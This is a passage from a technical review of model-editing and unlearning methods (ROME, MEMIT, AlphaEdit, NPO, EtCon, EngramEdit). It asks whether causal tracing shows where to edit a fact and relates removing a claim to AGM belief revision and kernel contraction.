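$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. If each edit closes its intended share, all six contribute equally. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), which uses MEMIT as its representative editing method, explains why the layers have to be edited in order. Changing an early MLP alters the activations that every later MLP receives, so MEMIT has to collect the keys again before editing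 each layer.

Within a layer, MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts into a matrix $K_1$ and the changes it wants in their values into $R$. The update is

$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

where the average runs over keys sampled from ordinary text. ROME's exact constraint is gone. Errors on old and new associations now count towards the same sum, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old ones. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value.

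In the two-number example, with $C_0 = C$ and a single edited layer, this formula moves the output for the Space Needle only 40% of the way, to (0.6, 0.4), so it still favours Seattle. The output for the market moves by 20% of the gap, compared with 50% under ROME. MEMIT changes the neighbours less because it doesn't require the edit to be met exactly. Later layers can make up some of the shortfall, since MEMIT recalculates the gap at each step.

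### Editing where other facts have no footprint

MEMIT also damages the model when its edits are applied in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on neighbouring facts declines steadily as the edits accumulate.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by restricting the direction of each change. Suppose the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect. If a change $\Delta'$ satisfies $\Delta' K_0 = 0$, then $(W + \Delta')K_0 = WK_0$, and every protected key returns its old value. Such changes lie in the null space of $K_0$, so they act only on the part of an input that is orthogonal to every protected key.

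AlphaEdit finds these directions from $K_0K_0^T$, with keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It decomposes the matrix into eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the protected keys use that direction. It keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of $\hat{U}$ and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T$. It then solves

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\; \|(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

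The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

In the two-number example, the landmarks' keys use both dimensions, so the null space contains only zero and AlphaEdit couldn't change anything. If only the Smith Tower needed protection, AlphaEdit could change how the matrix treats the first number of each key, which would change the output for the market but not for the Smith Tower.

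Real layers have thousands of dimensions and therefore more room. But eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring prompts, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, both well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

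| Method | Weights changed | New association | Old associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Met exactly | Smallest total squared error |
| MEMIT | One matrix in each of several layers | Met approximately | Weighed against the new ones |
| AlphaEdit | Same as MEMIT | Met approximately | Nearly fixed for the sampled keys |

All three methods leave attention and the first matrix of each MLP fixed. They also all require a new object.

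### Removal by training

Removal methods usually start from a forget set, a list of prompts $x$ with the answers $y$ that the model should lose. Ordinary training makes such answers more likely, and gradient ascent reverses it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

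where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer under weights $\theta$. As that probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the loss has no minimum at which training could stop. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the training steps remain about the same size even for an example the classifier has already forgotten. In their experiments with language models, gradient ascent soon led to gibberish.

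Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making training more stable.

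The derivative shows how this works. Let $r$ be the ratio of the two probabilities. Each example then gets the gradient that it would get under gradient ascent, multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and the factor is 1. If $\beta = 1$ and training has cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.80 to 0.08, then $r = 0.1$ and the factor is about 0.18, so this example influences further training much less. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. NPO slows the drift towards gibberish but doesn't rule it out.

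To protect other knowledge, researchers add a retain set of answers that the model should keep, with the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Another option is to penalise differences from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The retain set has a similar role to $C$ in ROME, but it constrains the model's answers instead of the values in one layer. Any weight can change, and nothing explicitly protects facts outside the retain set.

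In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested removal on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose biographies a model learns and then has to forget. Earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of this material, while versions of negative preference optimization (NPO) gave reasonable results at 50%. TOFU specifies what to remove, but for a real claim someone has to decide, which is hard when other facts imply the claim.

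### No object to aim at

An edit that replaces "Seattle" with "Paris" has a clear goal, because the engineer can check whether the model now outputs "Paris". If the goal is only to stop the model from outputting "Seattle", ROME's search for a value has nothing to maximise. Setting the value to zero wouldn't help, because it would delete everything the layer adds about the Space Needle.

Gradient ascent and NPO don't require a new object, but the probability they remove from "Seattle" shifts to other answers. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80, "Tacoma" 0.10 and everything else together 0.10. If training cuts "Seattle" to 0.08 and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, "Tacoma" rises to 0.46. It is now the model's most likely answer for the tower's location, although nobody chose it.

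The alternative is to train the model to give a chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues list two kinds, a refusal such as "I don't know" and a placeholder, which is random but plausible information. A refusal makes no new claim about the subject, but the model might learn to refuse related questions that it should answer. A placeholder keeps the text natural but makes a new false claim. ChatGPT had invented a murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and replacing it with another false claim would be a poor remedy for him.

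A third possibility is to aim for a flat distribution. A flat distribution over the whole vocabulary would make the model produce mostly nonsense. It could instead be flat over cities, but someone would have to list the cities, and the model would still name one each time it answers.

Zhang and colleagues define the ideal result as the model that training without the forget set would have produced. This target is clear for TOFU, where the biographies to be removed are known, but it works less well for Holmen. The murder story may not have appeared in any training document, so a model trained without any text about him could lack the correct association with his home town and still generate a false story about a crime.

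### How the methods fare on newer models

Recent tests mostly use small open models. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and confirmed the original probability scores. On Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of edited prompts, matching its best result on the older models. Its score on neighbouring prompts fell from 84.0% to 80.0%, a smaller drop than on the older models. Its score on paraphrases was 88.8%, compared with at least 93.4% on the older models.

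Suresh and Hariharan report that AlphaEdit failed on two other models, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3. On Gemma-2 2B, success on CounterFact reached only 45.3%. They attribute this to a step that rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because, in their set-up, the unedited model already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities when one was the right answer, which suggests a problem with the test.

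After 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models tested at that scale. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, but it is unclear whether this recovery is real. After 2,000 edits, some models produced incoherent text even though their probability scores looked fine. It is also unclear whether the edits or the published code caused this.

Editing methods score much lower when the model has to write its own answer. Many standard tests use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer and only has to predict the next one. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write until it stopped and asked another language model to judge the result. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, AlphaEdit succeeded on 61.0% of edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MEMIT succeeded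 on less than 1% in both. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Suresh and Hariharan, who edited in batches, so the type of test explains only part of the gap.

### Consolidating an edit

Li and colleagues think an edit can change the stored association without changing how the model writes, so their method, EtCon, has two stages.

In the first, the original model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers replace the final answer with the new one. They then fine-tune selected MLP layers on this text. For each token, let $r_t$ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability before the edit. The training loss simplifies to

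$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_t,\, 1 + \epsilon)\big]$$

Once a token is $1 + \epsilon$ times as likely as before, making it even more likely brings no further gain. This limits how much a single edit can change the weights.

The second stage uses a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several complete answers to each question, and each answer scores higher for a correct final answer, the required format, brevity, and reasoning that agrees with that final answer. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for their question more likely.

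On the zsRE question set, EtCon's edits succeeded 69.4% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 15.9% for AlphaEdit. The locality score fell from 28.5% to 24.4%. EtCon's second stage, which uses GRPO, also helped other editing methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised AlphaEdit's success from 18.7% to 50.4%, but without a prior edit it raised success only from 2.8% to 5.2%. GRPO can reinforce only answers the model sometimes gives, which is probably why it needs the edit first.

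EtCon is also designed for replacement. Its score compares the model's answer with a supplied new one, so anyone using it to remove a claim would first have to decide which answers to reward.

### Facts in a separate memory

Alongside the usual layers, some recent models have a large table of vectors for n-grams (short runs of tokens), which is easier to edit than an MLP. When an n-gram such as "of Alex" appears in the text, the model looks up its vector and feeds it into the computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with such a table. Its method changes only the table.

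EngramEdit starts like ROME, with a search for a change $\delta$ in the memory's output that would produce the new object. It uses one shared $\delta$ for several wordings of the fact, because different wordings can look up different n-grams. It then has to divide the change among the vectors in the table. Let $A$ be a matrix with a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram, with a 1 wherever the wording uses the n-gram. If the rows of $B$ are the desired changes and the rows of $U$ are the updates $u_j$ to the vectors, EngramEdit solves

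$$\min_U\; \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u_j\|^2, \qquad U = (A^TA + \Lambda)^{-1}A^TB$$

where $\Lambda$ is now the diagonal matrix of the penalties $\lambda_j$. Short and common n-grams get larger penalties because unrelated text is more likely to use them. This is another least-squares compromise like MEMIT's, except that the engineer can see which phrases share a vector.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the method succeeded on 99.5% of edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases, and the score on unrelated prompts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. MoEEdit, which edits the model's ordinary weights, scored 99.1%, 67.1% and 63.5% on the same three measures.

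Plain fine-tuning of the n-gram vectors at the subject's name also scored 85.2% on unrelated prompts, but only 59.1% on paraphrases. Most of the locality therefore seems to come from the separate memory, while the extra wordings and the joint solution help the edit carry over to paraphrases. About 2% of the test paraphrases used none of the vectors updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of the paraphrase failures.

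When the researchers switched off the updates for a fact, the model again ranked the old object above the new one. Switching off the same number of other updates made no difference, so the new answer depends on the changed vectors. EngramEdit never changes the weights in the rest of the network, so any association with the old object there remains.

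## Does knowing where a fact is recalled tell you where to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT edit the middle MLP layers because, in causal tracing, restoring those layers' activations brings back the correct answer after the input has been corrupted. The reasoning is that changing the layer that recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle should be the best way to stop the model from placing the tower there. Tracing alone can't confirm this, so researchers have to compare traces with the results of edits.

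Meng and colleagues supported the inference by showing that, averaged over many facts, ROME worked well at roughly the layers where tracing effects were strongest. This doesn't show that tracing helps with any particular fact. Suppose one fact traces to layer 5 and another to layer 9, and edits at either layer work equally well for both facts, while edits at the last layer fail. Average tracing effects and average editing success would both be high in the lower layers and low at the top, but tracing either fact wouldn't help in choosing between layers 5 and 9.

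### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for individual facts in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 28 layers. From about a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at each layer. They then used ROME to replace the fact at nine different layers, one layer per edit, and scored every edit:

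$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

The score is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved. For example, if the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.10 to 0.82, the score is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit score. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If the usual reasoning were right, it would be positive, because a fact would be easier to edit at a layer where its trace is strong.

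The team also tried to predict the scores from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for:

| Prediction based on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added almost nothing.

Most of the variation behind the 94.7% probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer. That also left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing added little even on paraphrases, where scores varied more. There, the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

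Perhaps most facts are spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer affects part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts that had strong tracing effects in only a few layers, and tracing again added only 0.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another set of questions, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

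### Would tracing help more with removal?

ROME is usually used to replace an association, but the old association's location may plausibly matter more when the goal is to remove it. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more tasks, some of them closer to what causal tracing measures. They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column shows the largest increase in $R^2$, with any of these methods, from adding tracing results to a regression that used only the layer.

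| Task | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false object likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct object unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct object more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make the correct object likely even when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

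Tracing helped most with fact forcing, an editing task that has no practical use but uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Even there, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 66.6%.

Fact erasure is the task closest to removal, and tracing was nearly useless for it. But the team counted an erasure as successful if the correct object became less probable on the original prompt, with paraphrases as a further check. They did not ask for the fact in a different format or retrain the model to see whether the fact came back. The result is therefore about whether the model gives the answer, and removal may require more than that.

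### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. They did not test this idea. One reason to doubt it is that later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so one might expect the place where information enters the residual stream to matter more.

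An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea that an edit overrides the old association. When they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) became the top token only at layer 42 of 48. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had swapped one stored country for another, the new answer should have become the top token at about the same depth as the old one. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7 for this fact, but an edit there gave similar results. This is only one example, but it shows how an edit could succeed without changing the weights that produced the old answer.

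Overriding an association is enough for replacement if the only aim is to make the model say "Paris". It is worse for removal, because a differently worded question might still trigger the old association.

### Editing the layers that look the fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help if it finds the right stage of recall. Causal tracing ranks parts of a model by their effect on its output, so it can favour the parts that extract an answer and put it into the required form. Editing those parts leaves the fact available to other parts. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that first add a fact to the subject's vector, a stage they called fact lookup.

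Their main dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football. At each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in these layers. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so the team first found the components that act directly on the answer, and then the MLPs that influence the answer through those components.

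The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen weights, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and the model's performance on ordinary text. For comparison, they used causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, to select the same number of weights. They also trained randomly chosen weights, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

The goal of one experiment was to remove every basketball player's sport from the models without replacing it with another. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport afterwards.

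| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After training changed the weights that attribution patching selected, the models never completed the original prompt with "basketball", so the removal looked perfect on that prompt. But they still chose "basketball" in about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

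Localization looks less impressive when compared with training the whole model. Whole-model training lowered accuracy to 19.6%, already below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Fact lookup did better, lowering it to 11.0%, and kept slightly more general knowledge, scoring 61.3% on a standard exam compared with 59.5%. But most of fact lookup's advantage over causal tracing came from causal tracing's poor results.

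Fact-lookup edits had a clearer advantage at replacing facts. When the team gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, all the methods did about equally well on the original prompt, but only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40% higher than that of the alternatives. They also did best on multiple-choice questions for CounterFact.

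### Can retraining bring the fact back?

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes whose sports had been changed, then tested them on the other half. If the edit had erased the links between the athletes and their sports, retraining on the first half should not improve the model's answers about the second. Up to 63% of the lost information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

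This is weaker support for fact lookup than it seems, because training the whole model, all the MLPs or even random weights gave competitive results, and because it comes from a single task. On CounterFact, no method let the model recover more than 7%, so the test could hardly distinguish between the methods. When the team changed every player of one sport to golf, every model recovered completely, because the answer for the rest could be inferred from the first half of the players.

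The researchers also probed the edited models for the old answers. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, probes could still identify the original sport in the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. This was partly unavoidable, because both methods had mostly selected late MLPs in Gemma-7B, and changing a late layer can't alter the vectors in earlier ones. Still, it offers a good explanation for the multiple-choice results. The early layers still supplied the sport, and a new question format could draw on it by another route.

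Because of those late layers, causal tracing's poor results in this comparison don't show that ROME's usual layers are a bad choice. Meng and colleagues traced facts to the early and middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name, which are much closer to the fact-lookup layers. Guo and colleagues used causal tracing to rank parts of the network for fine-tuning, and the top-ranked parts differed between models.

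### One layer or a region

Part of the problem is that tracing is too imprecise to pick out a single layer. ROME edits only one layer, but when Benz and colleagues worded the Eiffel Tower's location in three ways, the wordings traced to three different layers, all within a span of one sixth of the network. An engineer who chose a layer by tracing would have to choose a wording first. This variation doesn't account for the main finding of Hase and colleagues, because they traced and edited each fact with the same prompt.

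Tracing is a better guide for a whole region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a direct test on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked tokens. The researchers used MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact facts at once, moved the edit through the network in four-layer windows, and compared its success with the average tracing effect. In LLaDA, the two rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean both ranked the windows identically). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen.

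Faulty tracing is an unlikely explanation for Dream, because two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLPs, ranked its layers almost exactly as tracing did. Edits also worked in layers that contribute less to recall.

Tracing did point to the right position in the prompt. In both models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and much worse after it. But the team did not rely on tracing to pick the layers. They tried every window and kept the one that did best on the edited prompts and their paraphrases:

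| Model | Layers chosen |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1–4 |
| LLaDA | 4–7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7–10 |
| Dream | 4–7 |

Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights, yet its best window was different, so copying the setting from a related model is risky.

A good location doesn't guarantee a good edit either. In LLaDA, MEMIT succeeded on 92% of CounterFact edits when the new object was a single token, but on only 26.5% of edits in another dataset, where objects had four tokens. LLaDA fills in a longer answer over several steps, and the researchers had optimised the edit only for when the whole answer was still masked. When they included partly filled answers and allowed more optimisation steps, success rose to 73% without changing the layer. The extra optimisation steps alone raised it to only 39%.

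### Do the findings conflict?

These papers conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit for it, but the average tracing curve could still point to a useful region. They recommend always editing an early-to-middle MLP, whatever the trace of the individual fact. Guo and colleagues chose layers in the same part of the network for facts about athletes, and they also found that editing where causal tracing pointed was often no better than training the whole model.

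The remaining disagreement is about removal. Hase and colleagues showed that the location of a fact has almost no bearing on how far an edit can lower the probability of the old answer. Guo and colleagues showed that the choice of weights affects whether the model can still give that answer in another format. These findings can both be true. Settling whether localization helps with a single claim would take an experiment that neither team ran: locating many facts one by one, removing each at several layers, and checking whether the location predicts which removals hold up under multiple-choice questions and retraining.

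The editing method matters too. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 new facts by training small add-on matrices (LoRA) in different parts of the network. On questions that went beyond the training examples, the model scored 63.1% when they trained late layers and 20.4% when they trained early ones. Late layers also beat early ones in the four other models they tested. This seems to contradict the advice for ROME and MEMIT, but the task was different, since the model was learning new facts and didn't have to stop asserting an old claim. Training all the layers gave the highest score, 82.0%, but training only late layers did 23.8 percentage points better at not applying a new fact where it didn't belong.

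The best layer also depends on what the edit has to preserve. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, using text the unedited model had written about it. Edits at later layers generally disturbed this description less, although edits at earlier layers did better on most of the other measures. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false murder story about a man but still state his home town might therefore accept a slightly weaker edit at a later layer.

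### What an engineer can conclude

For replacement with ROME or MEMIT, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token are a sensible place to start. The engineer should then try several layers on a sample of other facts in the same model and keep the one that works best. There is little reason to trace each new fact first, which can also take longer than testing layers. On a single GPU, Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours to trace their 652 facts in GPT-J and about eight hours to edit them across the model's layers with one method.

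For removing a fact, both editing the fact-lookup MLPs and training the whole model are worth trying, since training the whole model did nearly as well in the basketball test. Comparing against edits to randomly chosen weights would show whether the localization helped. Nearly all of these methods look equally good on the original prompt, so the choice between them should be based on tests in other formats.

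Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models larger than GPT-J, and the largest model in any of these studies had 14 billion weights. A successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, because ROME could make GPT-J give a new answer by editing almost any layer, including many that, according to causal tracing, had little to do with the old answer.

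## Which other beliefs must go when a claim is given up?

An engineer can remove a claim and still leave the model with everything needed to infer it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. A model has to stop asserting that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. But it has also learned that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier, and anyone who extracts these two facts can work out the rest. The example also includes the marriage from Xavier's side, which makes four facts:

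- C, the target claim: Camila's child is Wyatt.
- A: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- B: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- D: Xavier's wife is Camila.

A and B imply C by the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's, and D can replace B in this inference. Removing only C would therefore be superficial, because the others still imply it. Deep removal requires removing either A or both B and D.

Logicians and computer scientists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, under the name of belief revision. Their theory describes how an ideal reasoner should change its beliefs.

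### Belief sets and contraction

The standard account comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known as AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on changes to legal codes. Legislators who repeal a norm face a similar problem if the remaining norms still imply it.

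AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences $K$ that is closed under logical consequence. This means $K = \text{Cn}(K)$, where $\text{Cn}(K)$ is everything that follows from $K$. No person has worked out all the consequences of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the set as what someone is *committed* to believing.

There are three ways to change a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence $p$ and everything that then follows, and is written $K + p$. Contraction, written $K \div p$, gives up $p$ without adopting anything new, so it is the counterpart of removal. Revision adds $p$ and keeps the result consistent, which AGM usually achieves by first giving up the opposite of $p$:

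$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To come to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, a reasoner first gives up the belief that it isn't, along with enough other beliefs that the remaining ones don't imply that it isn't. The reasoner then adds the new belief. Replacing a claim, like removing one, therefore involves choosing which other beliefs to give up.

AGM sets six basic conditions, or postulates, for contraction:

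| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div p = \text{Cn}(K \div p)$ | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | $p \notin K \div p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth | The belief really goes |
| Inclusion | $K \div p \subseteq K$ | Nothing new comes in |
| Vacuity | If $p \notin K$, then $K \div p = K$ | Giving up something one doesn't believe changes nothing |
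| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K \div p = K \div q$ | The wording of the belief makes no difference |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$ | Adding the belief back restores all the old beliefs |

Closure and success together amount to deep removal. The remaining set of beliefs contains everything it implies and doesn't contain $p$, so it can't imply $p$.

Of the six postulates, only recovery limits how much a reasoner may lose when giving up a belief. A reasoner who gave up the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child by forgetting everything except the truths of logic would still satisfy the other five.

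### Partial meet contraction

To build a contraction, AGM starts from the largest parts of $K$ that don't imply $p$. Each of these is a remainder, and adding any other sentence from $K$ to a remainder would bring $p$ back. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps whatever the chosen ones have in common:

$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp p)$$

Here $K \perp p$ is the set of all remainders. Logicians call this partial meet contraction. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

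If we use only the four facts about Camila's family and ignore their other consequences, the remainders for C are {A} and {B, D}. A reasoner who selects {A} gives up the marriage, and one who selects {B, D} gives up Xavier's fatherhood. If neither seems better, the reasoner selects both and keeps only what they share, which here is nothing.

Selecting every remainder has much stranger results in a closed belief set. Suppose the reasoner also believes that Paris is in France. The set contains C, so it also contains "if Paris is in France, then Camila's child is Wyatt", because in classical logic a conditional follows from its second half. This conditional and the belief about Paris together imply C, so some remainders keep the conditional and lack the belief about Paris. A reasoner who keeps only what all the remainders share would therefore stop believing that Paris is in France after a correction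 about Camila's family, and this would not break any of the six postulates.

In a language model, losing beliefs unrelated to the claim would be a failure of locality. Logicians have since proposed further conditions to rule this out. One approach divides the beliefs into groups that share no elementary statements, and protects every group unrelated to the claim. These conditions are compatible with the original AGM postulates but aren't among them.

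### Belief bases and kernels

People believe the conditional about Paris and Camila only because it follows from other things they believe. Sven Ove Hansson developed a version of the theory that starts from a belief base, a set of sentences that the reasoner holds independently. All other beliefs are derived from the base, and the reasoner loses them when the sentences that support them are removed. If the base consists of A, B, C, D and the sentence about Paris, every remainder contains the sentence about Paris, so the reasoner keeps that belief whichever remainders they select.

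Hansson also proposed a more direct way to find what has to go, called kernel contraction. A kernel is a set of sentences that implies $p$ but would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. As Fermé, Saez and Sanz define it, a set $X$ is a $p$-kernel of a base $S$ when

$$X \subseteq S, \qquad X \vdash p, \qquad \text{and no } X' \subset X \text{ has } X' \vdash p$$

where $X \vdash p$ means that $X$ implies $p$. The reasoner then uses an incision function, which picks at least one sentence from every kernel, and removes the sentences it picks. Once every kernel has lost a member, nothing that remains can imply $p$.

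For Camila, the kernels are {C}, {A, B} and {A, D}. The set {A, B, D} also implies C, but it isn't a kernel because either B or D could be left out. C has to go because it is the only member of its kernel. Removing A breaks both of the other kernels, while a reasoner who keeps A has to remove both B and D. So there are two minimal removal sets, {C, A} and {C, B, D}.

An incision function can also remove more than it needs to. Suppose it picks B from {A, B} and A from {A, D}. The reasoner then gives up A, B and C and keeps only D, although B could have stayed once A was gone. Partial meet contraction can't produce this result, since {D} is neither a remainder nor the intersection of several remainders.

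Rocha and Wassermann explain in *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere* that two postulates for belief bases differ on this case. *Core-retainment* allows a sentence to be removed only if adding it to some part of the base makes that part imply the target. B meets this condition because A doesn't imply C alone but does with B. *Relevance* also requires that part to contain everything the reasoner kept, which here means D. Removing B fails this test because A and D already imply C without it. Rocha and Wassermann conclude from their survey of such postulates that none captures minimal change in every setting.

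### Entrenchment

To choose between {C, A} and {C, B, D}, the reasoner needs some reason to prefer keeping one belief to keeping another. Gärdenfors proposed a ranking by *entrenchment*, in which a belief ranks higher the more useful it is in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature would normally rank above a single observation, because it explains more. Write $p \le q$ if $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$. The ranking has to be transitive and meet four other conditions:

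- If $p$ implies $q$, then $p \le q$, since a reasoner can't give up $q$ and keep $p$.
- Either $p$ or $q$ is at most as entrenched as "$p$ and $q$".
- If the beliefs are consistent, the sentences that rank lowest are exactly those the reasoner doesn't believe.
- Only logical truths can rank highest.

It follows that "$p$ and $q$" is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two.

When the reasoner gives up $p$, an old belief $q$ survives if

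$$p < (p \lor q)$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The formula looks odd, but there is a simple idea behind it. If $p$ turned out to be false, a firmly held "$p$ or $q$" would still give $q$. Contraction by this formula coincides with partial meet contraction that always selects remainders by a transitive preference.

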